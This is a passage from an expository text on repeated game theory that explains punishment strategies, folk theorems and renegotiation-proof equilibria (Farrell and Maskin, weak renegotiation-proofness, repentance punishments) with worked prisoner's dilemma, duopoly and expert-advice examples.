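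Comparing players in pairs is enough because subgame perfection only requires deterring one player at a time. When player 2 is supposed to punish player 1, player 2 must expect to do worse after being punished than after punishing. The players therefore need a separate set of payoffs to follow each player's punishment, so that every player gets less after being punished than after anyone else is punished.

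Abreu and colleagues build these payoffs by averaging. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, each pair of players ranks some two feasible outcomes in opposite ways. The payoffs that follow player 1's punishment are a weighted average of all these outcomes, ordered from player 1's worst to best, with the greatest weight on the worst. Each player's average is built in the same way, with the same weights, so every player does worse under their own average than under anyone else's.

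The condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time. In other games, players with equivalent payoffs can sometimes punish each other jointly, as in the two-player construction.

For games that violate the condition, Wen replaced the minmax payoff with a higher floor, the effective minmax payoff, which Benoît and Krishna also use. Player 1's effective minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the players can hold player 1 to when any one player whose payoffs are equivalent to player 1's, including player 1, can switch to a best reply. In the matching game this floor is 1/4. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their floor.

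Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) show that rewards can sometimes be designed to keep the offender's average payoff exactly at the minmax payoff. Suppose minmax payoffs are zero, and an offender loses 1 in each round of punishment while a punisher loses 2. After each round, the players end the punishment with a fixed probability and move to a reward phase that gives the offender 0.05 and the punisher 0.5 per round. At δ = 0.99, a probability of about 0.2 makes the offender's later gains offset the losses, while the punisher averages about 0.38. This requires the minmax payoffs to lie inside the set of feasible payoffs, so that the punisher's reward can be large enough relative to the offender's.

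### Punishments that require randomizing

So far the punishers' actions have been easy to check. That changes when the punishers have to randomize. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, give this example:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses M | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses T** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

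Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1/2 by choosing L and R with equal probability. But R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L. Without some further incentive, player 2 would choose R every time, and player 1 would reply with B and get 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin make the punisher's bonus depend on which actions the punisher took. A punisher who chose actions with lower immediate payoffs gets a slightly larger bonus later, and one who chose actions with higher immediate payoffs gets a smaller one. The difference exactly cancels the advantage of the higher-payoff actions, so the punisher is indifferent and willing to randomize as required. The players treat any action outside the required mix as a deviation. As δ approaches 1, the adjustments become small compared with the bonus, so they are always feasible.

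However, the adjustments have to be exact. If player 1 chooses T, player 2 gives up 3 by choosing L instead of R. To make up for this, player 2's average payoff from the next round onward must rise by 3(1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.33 if δ is 0.9 but 0.16 if δ is 0.95. Players who are slightly wrong about δ will set the compensation too high or too low, and player 2 will no longer be willing to randomize.

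Cavounidis and colleagues therefore ask which equilibria survive at every sufficiently high δ. They prove that in such an equilibrium, players can randomize only between actions that give them the same payoff in the current round. The difference in total payoff between two actions is a sum of terms in powers of δ. If this sum is zero across a range of δ, every term must be zero, including the one for the current round.

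In the example, player 2 can still mix L and M, which both yield 0. Choosing L three quarters of the time holds player 1 to 3/4. This is milder than the 1/2 that precise compensation makes possible, but harsher than the 1 that player 2 can impose without randomizing. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem with this revised minmax payoff, again assuming full dimensionality. Nothing changes in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish without randomizing. But if each player sees only a private, noisy signal of the other's action, and the signals are independent, permanent defection is the only equilibrium of that game that survives.

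### Punishing what only neighbours can see

Rewards for punishers also create a motive for false accusations. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who observe only their neighbours in a network and can send messages only to them. News of a deviation has to reach everyone before they can minmax the offender together. The punishers then get a bonus, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, so a player might accuse an innocent neighbour to collect it.

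Benso shows that players can overcome this problem if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the others connected. News can then travel by two separate routes, and no single player can block or forge it on both. Each message carries a random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. A neighbour who catches a player lying sends that number around the other way, so players further off can match it to the false message and disregard it. A ring of players meets the condition, but a line does not, because a player in the middle controls everything that passes between the two sides. Renault and Tomala had earlier shown that without 2-connectedness the folk theorem fails for some payoffs.

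### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

Researchers outside game theory call a version of this problem the second-order free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish defectors provide a public good. Those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others benefit without sharing the burden. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, suggested that groups might rely on metanorms, a willingness to punish people who do not enforce a norm.

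This seems to require a third level of punishment for those who ignore the metanorm, then a fourth, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin's constructions avoid the regress by treating failure to punish like any other offence. A player who shirks becomes the next offender, and so does anyone who fails to punish the shirker. This works only if the players can tell who shirked.

Some evidence suggests that people hold shirkers responsible. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, presented hypothetical cases to the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to get people to fight in wars with other groups. Respondents expressed punitive attitudes towards people who failed to punish and towards those who punished irresponsibly. These answers show what respondents approve of, but not whether they would accept a loss to enforce it.

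Strangers cannot single out a shirker. Gioffré and Tampieri (2025), in *Community enforcement and the cost of cooperation*, consider a population whose members meet in random, anonymous pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who sees a defection is supposed to defect from then on, so defection spreads through the population. This threat can deter the first defection, but a very patient player who has been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread.

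Gioffré and Tampieri find that this reluctance disappears when cooperation is costly enough relative to the benefit it gives the other player. Punishing here means ceasing to cooperate, which saves the punisher more when the cost of cooperating is higher. The cost-to-benefit ratio at which punishing becomes worthwhile is never more than 1/2, whatever the population size and δ. Higher costs also make the first defection more tempting, but for every population size and δ there is some cost at which players both cooperate and are willing to punish.

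Many societies instead leave punishment to specialists such as the police. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a group of producers who benefit from each other's efforts. An enforcer also benefits from these efforts and can harm a producer who shirks, but loses something by doing so. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating. The enforcer will therefore accept a loss up to the value of the future cooperation that would otherwise end.

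When the enforcer can do enough harm relative to what it gives up to punish, the arrangement that sustains the most cooperation has the enforcer punish an offender once, after which everyone immediately cooperates again. If the producers also withdrew their cooperation for a while, they would hurt the offender further, but they would also reduce the future benefits that make punishing worthwhile for the enforcer, who would then punish less. Adding punishment by the community helps only when the enforcer's punishments are less effective.

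## Why players might call off a punishment

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player gains by backing out of a punishment on their own. But players who can talk to each other might agree to back out together. Under grim trigger, a player who goes back to cooperating while the other still defects gets −1 instead of 0. If both go back at the same time, each gets 2.

### The objection

Farrell and Maskin doubt for this reason that players would carry out grim trigger. Their argument has six steps:

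1. At the start, the players agree on grim trigger because they believe it will let them cooperate in every round and get 2 each.
2. One of them defects. Grim trigger now prescribes mutual defection forever, which pays both 0.
3. Both would rather cooperate again and get 2.
4. The game ahead of them is the same as it was at the start. If they had good reason then to believe that they could sustain cooperation, they have the same reason now.
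5. They agree to forget the offence and start again.
6. A player who foresees this expects a defection to bring 3 once and 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that averages 2.1, which is more than the 2 from cooperating, so the threat deters nobody.

The folk theorem leaves players with many equilibria, and economists usually assume that they will settle on a good one. Farrell and Maskin point out that this assumption seems to require the players to negotiate before the first round. Players who can negotiate a good equilibrium at the start should be able to do so again after a defection. Negotiation therefore helps them reach good outcomes but also removes some of the threats that made those outcomes possible.

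The stick-and-carrot punishment in the duopoly has the same weakness. At δ = 9/32, colluding firms average 1/2 each, and the punishment lowers both averages to about 0.34. If both firms skip the stick, each gains 2/9 immediately and loses nothing later. But if they would always skip it, a firm could cheat on the collusion and gain 1/16 without being punished. Harsher punishments make the problem worse. At δ = 8/9, the harshest stick lowers each firm's average to 0, so cancelling it would raise each average by 1/2.

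*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) gives the example of a parent who tells a child, "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." Taken literally, this is a threat to ignore everything the child says after the first lie. The threat is subgame perfect, because a child whom nobody believes has no reason to tell the truth, and a parent has no reason to listen to a child who talks at random. But the parent would much prefer a fresh start, and the child probably knows this.

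### Weak renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin turned the objection into a further test. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations Pareto-dominates another, meaning that none is better for every player than another. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same test.

Grim trigger fails the test because its continuations give either 2 to both players or 0 to both. Stick-and-carrot punishments fail too, as does any other punishment that always treats two players alike. If both players get equal payoffs after every history, a continuation that is worse for one is also worse for the other. All the continuations would have to give the same payoffs to pass, and then defecting would not reduce a player's future payoffs.

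A punishment can survive renegotiation if it hurts the offender without hurting the player injured by the defection. Suppose the players respond to a defection with a continuation that gives the offender an average payoff of 0.5 and the injured player 2.5. The offender would like to return to payoffs of 2 each, but the injured player would refuse.

Behind the definition is a view about how much influence the past can have. Past rounds do not change the payoffs that are still available, so one could argue that they should not affect what players do next. Farrell and Maskin note that this view would rule out all threats and therefore all cooperation that rests on them. The usual equilibrium concepts give the past more influence:

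| Requirement | What players may do because of a past defection |
|---|---|
| The past is irrelevant | Nothing that they would not have done anyway |
| WRP | Move to another continuation, unless both players prefer one that they would follow after some other history |
| Subgame perfection | Move to any continuation from which no player gains by departing alone |
| Nash equilibrium | Threaten anything, even acts that the punisher alone would want to avoid |

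Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) is an intermediate position. Past play can determine which of several continuations the players follow, as long as none Pareto-dominates another, but it cannot hold them to a continuation when both would prefer to switch to another.

*Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* (2022) treats a threat as not credible if carrying it out would leave the punisher worse off than not punishing in the same situation. It concludes that the only credible equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round, whatever the discount factor.

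Repeating an equilibrium of the stage game whatever happens is always WRP, because there is only one continuation and so no other can dominate it. Permanent defection is therefore WRP at every δ, even though both players would prefer to cooperate. In his lecture notes, Debraj Ray (2006) attributes this problem to the definition, which compares only continuations of the same equilibrium. Stronger definitions also compare them with other equilibria.

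### Whether the players can talk

One reply to the objection is that the players may be unable to talk once the game has started. In Ray's notes, players discuss how to proceed and then "turn off all conversation". After a defection, each punishes because they expect the other to, and neither can propose an alternative. Players might also have learned from custom to expect punishment, without ever negotiating. The objection is weaker in their case, because nothing shows that they could negotiate later.

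Price-fixing rules in the United States and the European Union effectively prohibit conversations about collusion, but Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, observe that cartels commonly hold them anyway. They quote a document from a European case about wood pulp, in which a Finnish sales organisation promises to respect a Spanish producer's dominance in Spain if the Spanish firm raises its prices elsewhere, but says it would reconsider if it learned of prices below $360. Firms that can exchange messages like this can also offer to forgive each other.

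The timing of the talks matters as well. Suppose that after a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the players get a chance to talk before each round with probability *q*. If they talk, they restore cooperation, and until then they both defect. Cheating still gains a player 1, and each round of punishment still costs 2, but the punishment reaches each further round only with probability 1 − *q*. Deterrence then requires

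δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/3.

This is the condition for grim trigger with δ(1 − *q*) in place of δ. At δ = 0.9, the threat works if *q* is no more than about 0.63. In the duopoly under Nash reversion, the threshold for δ(1 − *q*) is 9/17 instead of 1/3, so *q* can be at most about 0.41. The threat fails only when players are fairly sure to talk before the punishment takes effect.

In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes a model developed with Bruno Strulovici in which players negotiate only occasionally. Whenever they do, they agree on efficient cooperation, and they keep punishments no longer than deterrence requires. Safronov acknowledges that one may question why talks should always end in an efficient agreement, since this amounts to forgiving the offender, but defends the assumption because it yields a testable prediction.

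Cooper and Kühn note that the literature as a whole relies on players always coordinating on an undominated continuation, by some unspecified means. Real talks can break down or turn to other matters. In Cooper and Kühn's own experiment, chat between rounds led to more collusion, apparently because cheated players used it to reproach the cheaters.

### Trusting a player who has just cheated

Farrell and Maskin's argument depends on the offender's self-interest rather than good character, which an injured party might reasonably doubt after a broken promise. Under grim trigger, both players cooperate out of self-interest, and the offence does not change the offender's interests. If the players restart grim trigger and would carry out the punishment next time, the offender does better by cooperating.

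Cooper and Kühn call a message credible if the sender would want to act on it once the other player believed it. They also require the players' proposals to be compatible. An offender's promise to cooperate under a restarted grim trigger can meet both conditions. Robert Aumann proposed the further condition that the sender should want the other player to believe the message only if it is true. The offender's promise fails this condition, because even an offender who planned to cheat again would want the other player to cooperate, and would then get 3 instead of 0. But the players' promises before the first round fail for the same reason, so Aumann's condition is no reason to distrust offenders in particular.

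A better reason to refuse a pardon is that the defection is evidence about the player who defected. In the standard model, both players know the payoffs and the discount factor, and neither defects under grim trigger when δ is high enough, so a defection has no explanation within the model. A real player who defects might have made a mistake, or might care less about the future than the other player had assumed. A player whose δ is below 1/3 would defect again after any pardon.

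Matthew Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that players who cheat early in the game will probably not be believed when they promise not to cheat again. In some games, this distrust makes much more cooperation possible than under Farrell and Maskin's approach, because a pardon is harder to get. In others, it rules out efficient equilibria, even when players are very patient.

Between patient players, though, distrust has to be severe to prevent a pardon. Suppose that a second offence would end cooperation for good. An injured party who pardons the offender averages 2 if the offender keeps the promise. If the offender breaks it, the injured party gets −1 once and 0 afterwards, an average of −0.1 at δ = 0.9. Refusing to pardon yields 0, so the injured party gains by pardoning if the offender is more than about 5 per cent likely to keep the promise. At δ = 1/3, where the future counts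 for less, the threshold is 25 per cent.

### What a pardon does to the next threat

After one pardon, it may be hard to refuse another. In Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), the injured party proposes to overlook the offence "just this once". But the reasons for a pardon are just as good after every later offence. An offender who could count on forgiveness would defect in every round and get 3 each time, while an injured party who kept cooperating would get −1. Permanent mutual defection would be better for the injured party, who should therefore refuse to grant the first pardon if it means all later offences will go unpunished.

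This reasoning seems to restore the threat but contradicts itself. If the injured party would refuse a pardon after the next offence, the offender has a reason to keep the promise to cooperate, so a pardon now is worth granting. But the same will be true after the next offence, so the injured party would grant a pardon then too. Ray's notes point out the paradox that if players would always drop a punishment to return to cooperation, they could not have sustained that cooperation in the first place.

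Farrell and Maskin see the paradox as an argument against grim trigger. Its supporters must argue that cooperation is sustainable because the players would accept mutual defection after an offence. But players who believe cooperation is sustainable have no reason to accept mutual defection. To avoid this problem, the players need a punishment that at least one of them would insist on carrying out.

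Pearce's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987) instead assumes that the players foresee the next pardon. In this theory, they will not switch to an equilibrium if, after some history, they would all rather restart it than continue it. Grim trigger fails this test, because after another defection both players would want to restart it again. A proposal to forgive the offence and return to grim trigger therefore does not undermine the threat. A proposal to switch to an equilibrium that passes the test still can, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has such equilibria, with punishments that benefit the injured party.

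The original agreement may also still bind the players after a pardon. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to an established social norm. Suppose the norm prescribes mutual defection after player 1 has cheated, but the two agree to cooperate instead. Player 2 can then defect, getting 3 and leaving player 1 with −1, which is worse for player 1 than the punishment. After that, player 2 can demand a return to the norm. Since neither player was carrying out the prescribed punishment, both count as having deviated at once, and the norm imposes no penalty. An offender who foresees this may prefer the punishment to the pardon.

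Farrell and Maskin assume that an old agreement has no force once the players have replaced it. This is most plausible when two parties made the agreement themselves and answer to nobody else. If a wider community upholds the norm, the offender and victim may not be able to suspend it by talking privately. Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) is necessary for an agreement to survive renegotiation, and mention the criticism that it is too weak. Pearce's and Asheim's arguments suggest instead that it may be too strong, since both allow some punishments that hurt everyone involved.

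## Punishments that compensate the injured party

Players who can renegotiate need a punishment that at least one of them would refuse to give up. A simple example in the prisoner's dilemma is the repentance punishment. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the injured party defects, and then both cooperate again. The offender gets −1 in that round and the injured party gets 3. A player who departs from this plan at any point, including during a punishment, becomes the next offender.

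From the start of the punishment, the players' average payoffs are

offender: (1 − δ) × (−1) + δ × 2 = 3δ − 1,

injured party: (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 2 = 3 − δ.

A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 immediately, getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 3 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The same condition applies to an offender who defects instead of repenting. The offender gains 1 immediately, getting 0 instead of −1, but loses 3 in the next round by having to repent when cooperation would otherwise have resumed. Defecting is already the injured party's best reply, since cooperating would bring 2 instead of 3 and a punishment in the next round.

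With δ at 0.9, the one-shot deviation principle gives these comparisons:

| Situation | Average from complying | Average from deviating once |
|---|---|---|
| Both should cooperate | 2 | 1.83 |
| The offender should repent | 1.7 | 1.53 |
| The injured party should defect | 2.1 | 1.73 |

Grim trigger also requires δ to be at least 1/3, and no punishment can sustain constant cooperation below that. Protecting the punishment from renegotiation therefore doesn't require more patient players here. When δ is exactly 1/3, the offender's average payoff is 0, as low as under grim trigger. When players are more patient, the punishment is milder than grim trigger but still deters them.

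The punishment begins as retaliation does under tit for tat, with the injured party defecting while the offender cooperates. The offender then goes back to cooperating instead of retaliating in turn. Under tit for tat, the injured party would rather forgive because the offender does retaliate.

### Why the injured party refuses a pardon

Suppose the offender proposes to skip the punishment and return to cooperation. The offender would gain 3, but the injured party would refuse, because it would get 2 instead of 3 in the current round and the same payoffs afterwards. The equilibrium has only three continuations: cooperation, the punishment of player 1 and the punishment of player 2. None is better for both players than another, so the equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP).

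The offender cannot improve the offer either, because no average payoffs the players could reach in this game give both of them more than the punishment does.

Repentance also makes it easier to trust a player who has just cheated. An injured party who pardons the offender gets −1 if the offender cheats again, but an injured party who defects during the punishment gets at least 0. A player whose δ is below 1/3 would refuse to repent, so repenting is some evidence that the offender is patient.

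The compensation is only partial. The injured party lost 3 in the round of the offence, getting −1 instead of 2, and recovers 1. The threat is still credible because the injured party gets a higher payoff from punishing than from forgiving.

In notes from 1983, Joseph Farrell conjectured that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme proved in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) that patient players can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. A reviewer of the published version (1989) called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In a reply, Farrell and Maskin credited van Damme with the correction and confirmed that renegotiation does not raise the discount factor δ needed for mutual cooperation.

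### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin worked out which agreements patient players can protect in this way in any two-player game. Suppose an agreement gives the players average payoffs *v*₁ and *v*₂, both above their minmax payoffs. To punish player 1, the players need a pair of actions that satisfies

player 1's payoff from a best reply to player 2's action < *v*₁,

player 2's payoff when both comply ≥ *v*₂.

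Punishing player 2 requires another pair of actions, with the roles reversed. If both pairs exist, the agreed payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) for every discount factor δ close enough to 1 (Farrell and Maskin, Theorem 1).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first pair punishes player 1 by having player 1 cooperate while player 2 defects, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3. Player 1's best reply is to defect, which would yield 0. Every individually rational agreement gives player 1 more than 0 and player 2 less than 8/3, so this pair can enforce any of them against player 1, including one that gives one player 2.5 and the other 0.5.

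In the equilibrium, the players respond to an offence by repeating the offender's punishment pair for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to the agreement. The punishment must last long enough that the offender would have earned more by complying throughout. If both players get 2 per round under the agreement, one round of punishment is enough, since an offender gets 3 − 1 = 2 over two rounds instead of the 4 from complying. A player who gets only 0.5 per round gives up less during punishment, and would still gain from offending if it lasted one round, getting 2 instead of 1. Two rounds are enough, since they leave that player with 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 1.5.

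A patient offender accepts the punishment because resisting only restarts it. An offender who keeps resisting gets less than the agreed payoff in every round, and the agreement never resumes. The punisher gets at least the agreed payoff throughout. If the punisher shirks, the players pardon the original offender and punish the shirker instead. The punishment always leaves the offender worse off than the agreement would, but never the punisher, so the two will not both want to abandon the punishment.

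The condition is almost necessary as well. For any WRP equilibrium, at any δ, there must be pairs of actions that satisfy it, except that player 1's best reply may yield exactly *v*₁. To see why, take the continuation that is worst for player 1 and look at its first round. Player 1's best reply in that round cannot yield more than *v*₁, or player 1 would deviate. Player 2 must average at least *v*₂ from the continuation, or both players would want to return to the agreement. Player 2 must also get at least this average in the first round itself. Otherwise the later rounds would be better than the whole for player 2, and, since this is player 1's worst continuation, no worse for player 1. The two would then want to skip the first round. (The full proof also deals with ties.)

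Fudenberg and Maskin's bonus for punishers can fail here because the punishers collect it only after minmaxing the offender, which lowers their own payoffs. The offender is also better off once the minmaxing ends, so everyone would gain by skipping it and starting the bonus phase immediately. In a WRP equilibrium, the harshest punishment has to benefit the punisher from its first round.

### A gap in the proof

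Thirty years later, economists corrected part of this theorem. If a single pair of actions yields the agreed payoffs, the players can repeat it. Otherwise, they have to switch between different outcomes, which changes the payoffs each player can expect from then on. The sequence must never reach a point where both players would rather jump to another part of it.

Farrell and Maskin chose the outcomes so that all these future payoffs would lie on a straight line through the agreed payoffs and those of a punishment pair. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gives a game in which this is impossible:

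| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses up** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses down** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

The players want average payoffs of 2.5 and 1. They could get these in a single round if a shared lottery chose between the cells, but not if each randomizes independently. Günther finds punishment pairs that meet the theorem's conditions but cannot be used for Farrell and Maskin's line, because in one round the players cannot reach any payoffs on that line beyond the agreement.

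Günther repaired the proof by using other outcomes and a different punishment, and concluded that the original conditions were sufficient. The later version, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), adopts "slightly more demanding" conditions. Kivinen and Kuzmics explain that at least one player must get strictly more than the agreed payoff when punishing the other. This requirement makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where a punisher gets 3 and no agreement gives either player that much.

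### Firms that choose quantities

In the duopoly with price 2 − X, the injured firm can take over the market while the offender stops producing. Suppose the firms normally produce 1/2 each. After an offence, the offender produces nothing for one round and the injured firm produces 4/3:

| | Collusion | Offender during punishment | Injured firm during punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1/2 | 0 | 4/3 |
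| Profit from complying | 1/2 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Profit from the best deviation | 9/16 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Gain from deviating | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

In all three columns, a firm that deviates earns 0 in the next round instead of 1/2. No firm deviates if δ × 1/2 is at least 1/9, so δ must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The best stick-and-carrot punishment requires a δ of at least 9/32, or about 0.28. For firms that share the market equally, a punishment that survives renegotiation can therefore work at a lower δ than the best punishment that treats both firms alike. The injured firm has no reason to cancel the punishment, because it earns 8/9 instead of 1/2 while the punishment lasts.

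Renegotiation does limit how unequally the firms can share the market. The injured firm has to produce a lot to keep a cheating offender's profit low, but this also lowers its own profit:

| Output of the injured firm | Its profit | Offender's profit from the best deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4/3 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 3/2 | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Let *s* be one firm's share of the full collusive profit of 1, so that the other firm gets 1 − *s*. If the first firm cheats, the other can limit its profit to *s* by producing 2 − 2√*s*, which earns the punisher 4√*s*(1 − √*s*). The punisher must earn at least 1 − *s*, which equals (1 − √*s*)(1 + √*s*). Dividing both sides by 1 − √*s* gives 4√*s* ≥ 1 + √*s*, so *s* must be at least 1/9. Farrell and Maskin show that *s* cannot equal 1/9.

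Each firm must therefore get more than a ninth of the profit. If the firms could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any split that gave both a positive profit. A firm can still get less than a ninth in a WRP equilibrium if the firms give up some of their joint profit, because the other firm's agreed payoff, which it must match when it punishes, is then lower.

In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, the limit comes from how much a punisher can earn. Two firms choose between high, low and "dirty" advertising, which turns a rival's heavy advertising against the rival. As punishment, the offender has to advertise heavily while the injured firm uses dirty advertising. The injured firm earns 2 and the offender loses 2, and the offender could get at most 0 by resisting. The firms can earn 3 between them, but no WRP equilibrium gives either firm more than 2, because a firm that was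 promised more would lose by punishing.

Payments between the players can remove such limits. A fine gives the injured party exactly what it takes from the offender, so the injured party does not have to earn its compensation in the market. Baliga and Evans (2000) show that patient players with enough money to pay each other can get arbitrarily close to any efficient and individually rational division, even under a stricter test called strong renegotiation-proofness.

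### Firms that choose prices

Renegotiation is a bigger obstacle when firms compete on price. Suppose demand and costs are as before, but each firm names a price and customers buy from the cheaper one. A single seller charging *p* earns *p*(2 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1 at *p* = 1.

An offender can undercut any predictable price by a tiny amount and earn almost everything the punisher would have earned. To punish firm 1, its profit from undercutting would have to stay below *v*₁ while firm 2 earned at least *v*₂, so *v*₁ would have to be greater than *v*₂. Punishing firm 2 would require *v*₂ to be greater than *v*₁. These conditions contradict each other, so if the firms do not randomize, only the one-shot equilibrium with zero profits is WRP.

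The punisher can do better by drawing its price at random, so that the offender doesn't know what price to undercut. If the punisher wants to limit the offender's profit to *π*, it chooses the probabilities so that

*p*(2 − *p*) × probability that the punisher's price is above *p* = *π*

for every *p* below 1 at which a sole seller would earn at least *π*. The offender then expects at most *π* from any price. The punisher, with the offender out of the market, expects *π*(1 − ln *π*). For the firms to share the full collusive profit, a firm with share *s* must satisfy *s*(1 − ln *s*) > 1 − *s*, which holds when *s* is above about 0.318. Each firm must get almost a third of the profit, compared with a ninth when they choose quantities.

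At that limit, the punisher's price varies between about 0.17 and 1. Farrell and Maskin assume that each player can see the probabilities the other used after each round, though they note that this is not strictly necessary.

The result for predictable prices depends on firms being able to undercut by arbitrarily small amounts. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, find that if firms must choose from a discrete set of prices, weak renegotiation-proofness rules out no relevant subgame perfect outcome. Suppose prices are multiples of 0.01 and the firms share the collusive profit equally. A punisher who charges 0.30 earns 0.51, which is more than the agreed 0.5, while an offender who undercuts at 0.29 earns only 0.496. Both parts of Farrell and Maskin's condition hold, but by such small margins that the firms must be very patient. Undercutting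 the collusive price gains a firm almost 0.5, so the offender must sell nothing for two rounds unless δ is extremely close to 1. An offender who could earn 0.496 by resisting accepts those two rounds only if δ is at least about 0.996.

### When punishment cannot pay

In some games, no punishment can reward the injured party enough. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but both get 0 in a tie. In the one-shot equilibrium, each player chooses each option with equal probability and wins a third of the time. The players could raise their average payoffs to 1/2 by taking turns to win, and patient players could sustain this in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

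In this game, the players can sustain only the one-shot payoffs of 1/3 each in a weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium, at every δ. An offender can always get at least as much by resisting as the punisher gets by punishing. If the punisher's most likely choice has a probability of 0.6, for example, an offender who resists can win 60 per cent of the time by choosing whatever beats it, and the punisher cannot win more often than that, even with the offender's help. Farrell and Maskin's condition therefore requires *v*₁ to be at least *v*₂ and *v*₂ to be at least *v*₁, so the players must have equal payoffs after every history. Punishments that always treat the two players alike do not survive renegotiation.

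This example depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose a win with paper pays 0.99 instead of 1. A punisher can then choose stone with probability 0.5025 and scissors otherwise. An offender who resists gets at most 0.4975, while one who complies by choosing scissors gives the punisher an average of 0.5025. Patient players can now sustain 1/2 each, for instance by having one player always choose scissors while the other tosses a coin to choose between stone and paper. The player who tosses the coin could gain an extra 1/2 by choosing stone for certain, and a single round of getting 0 would not quite deter this. Two rounds are enough, and an offender will accept them rather than resist if δ is at least about 0.9975.

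Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that such exceptions are rare. Almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has a WRP equilibrium with Pareto-efficient payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. "Almost every" means that a slight change in the payoffs can remove any exception, and that small enough changes to any other game do not make it an exception.

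The proof moves along the efficient payoffs, from player 2's favourite to player 1's. At player 2's favourite, the players can easily hold player 2 to the agreed payoff, because no efficient payoff gives player 2 more. At player 1's favourite, the same is true of player 1. Evans and Maskin show that somewhere in between, the players can hold either of them to the agreed payoff while the other gets at least as much as agreed. Small adjustments turn this borderline case into a usable punishment, except in unusual games. The theorem does not establish how evenly the resulting agreement divides the gains, and as the duopolies show, many other efficient agreements may fail.

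### Paying for honest advice

Kivinen and Kuzmics apply the same condition to advice. In each round, an expert observes something a decision-maker needs to know and sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts. The two partly disagree about the best action. The decision-maker would most like the expert to always tell the truth, and would then act on it without regard to the expert's wishes. Patient players can sustain this in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the decision-maker threatens to ignore the expert after a lie.

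No WRP equilibrium gives the decision-maker this payoff. To punish the expert without losing anything, the decision-maker would have to keep getting honest advice and acting on it selfishly, since nothing else gives as high a payoff. But if the decision-maker believes the advice, the expert can gain by lying, so the expert's payoff from resisting would exceed the agreed payoff. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that even payoffs close to the decision-maker's best are impossible, at any δ.

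The decision-maker therefore has to compromise. In one WRP equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker chooses actions between the two players' favourites. This gives the expert more to lose by lying. It also allows a punishment that the decision-maker would want to carry out, in which the expert still tells the truth but the decision-maker chooses actions closer to its own favourites.

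In one of Kivinen and Kuzmics's models, the expert always wants a higher action than the decision-maker does. A larger bias reduces the most the decision-maker can get in a weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium but doesn't affect the best subgame perfect payoff. In another model, the expert wants the highest possible action whatever the facts are, and greater uncertainty about the facts hurts the decision-maker and helps the expert. Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that players can observe each other's full strategies after each round, but their main result also holds if players see only the facts, the message and the action.

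## Rival accounts of renegotiation

Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) compares an equilibrium only with its own continuations, so even permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies it. Economists have proposed other tests, which differ in what the players may switch to and in what might prevent them from switching.

### Switching to any WRP equilibrium

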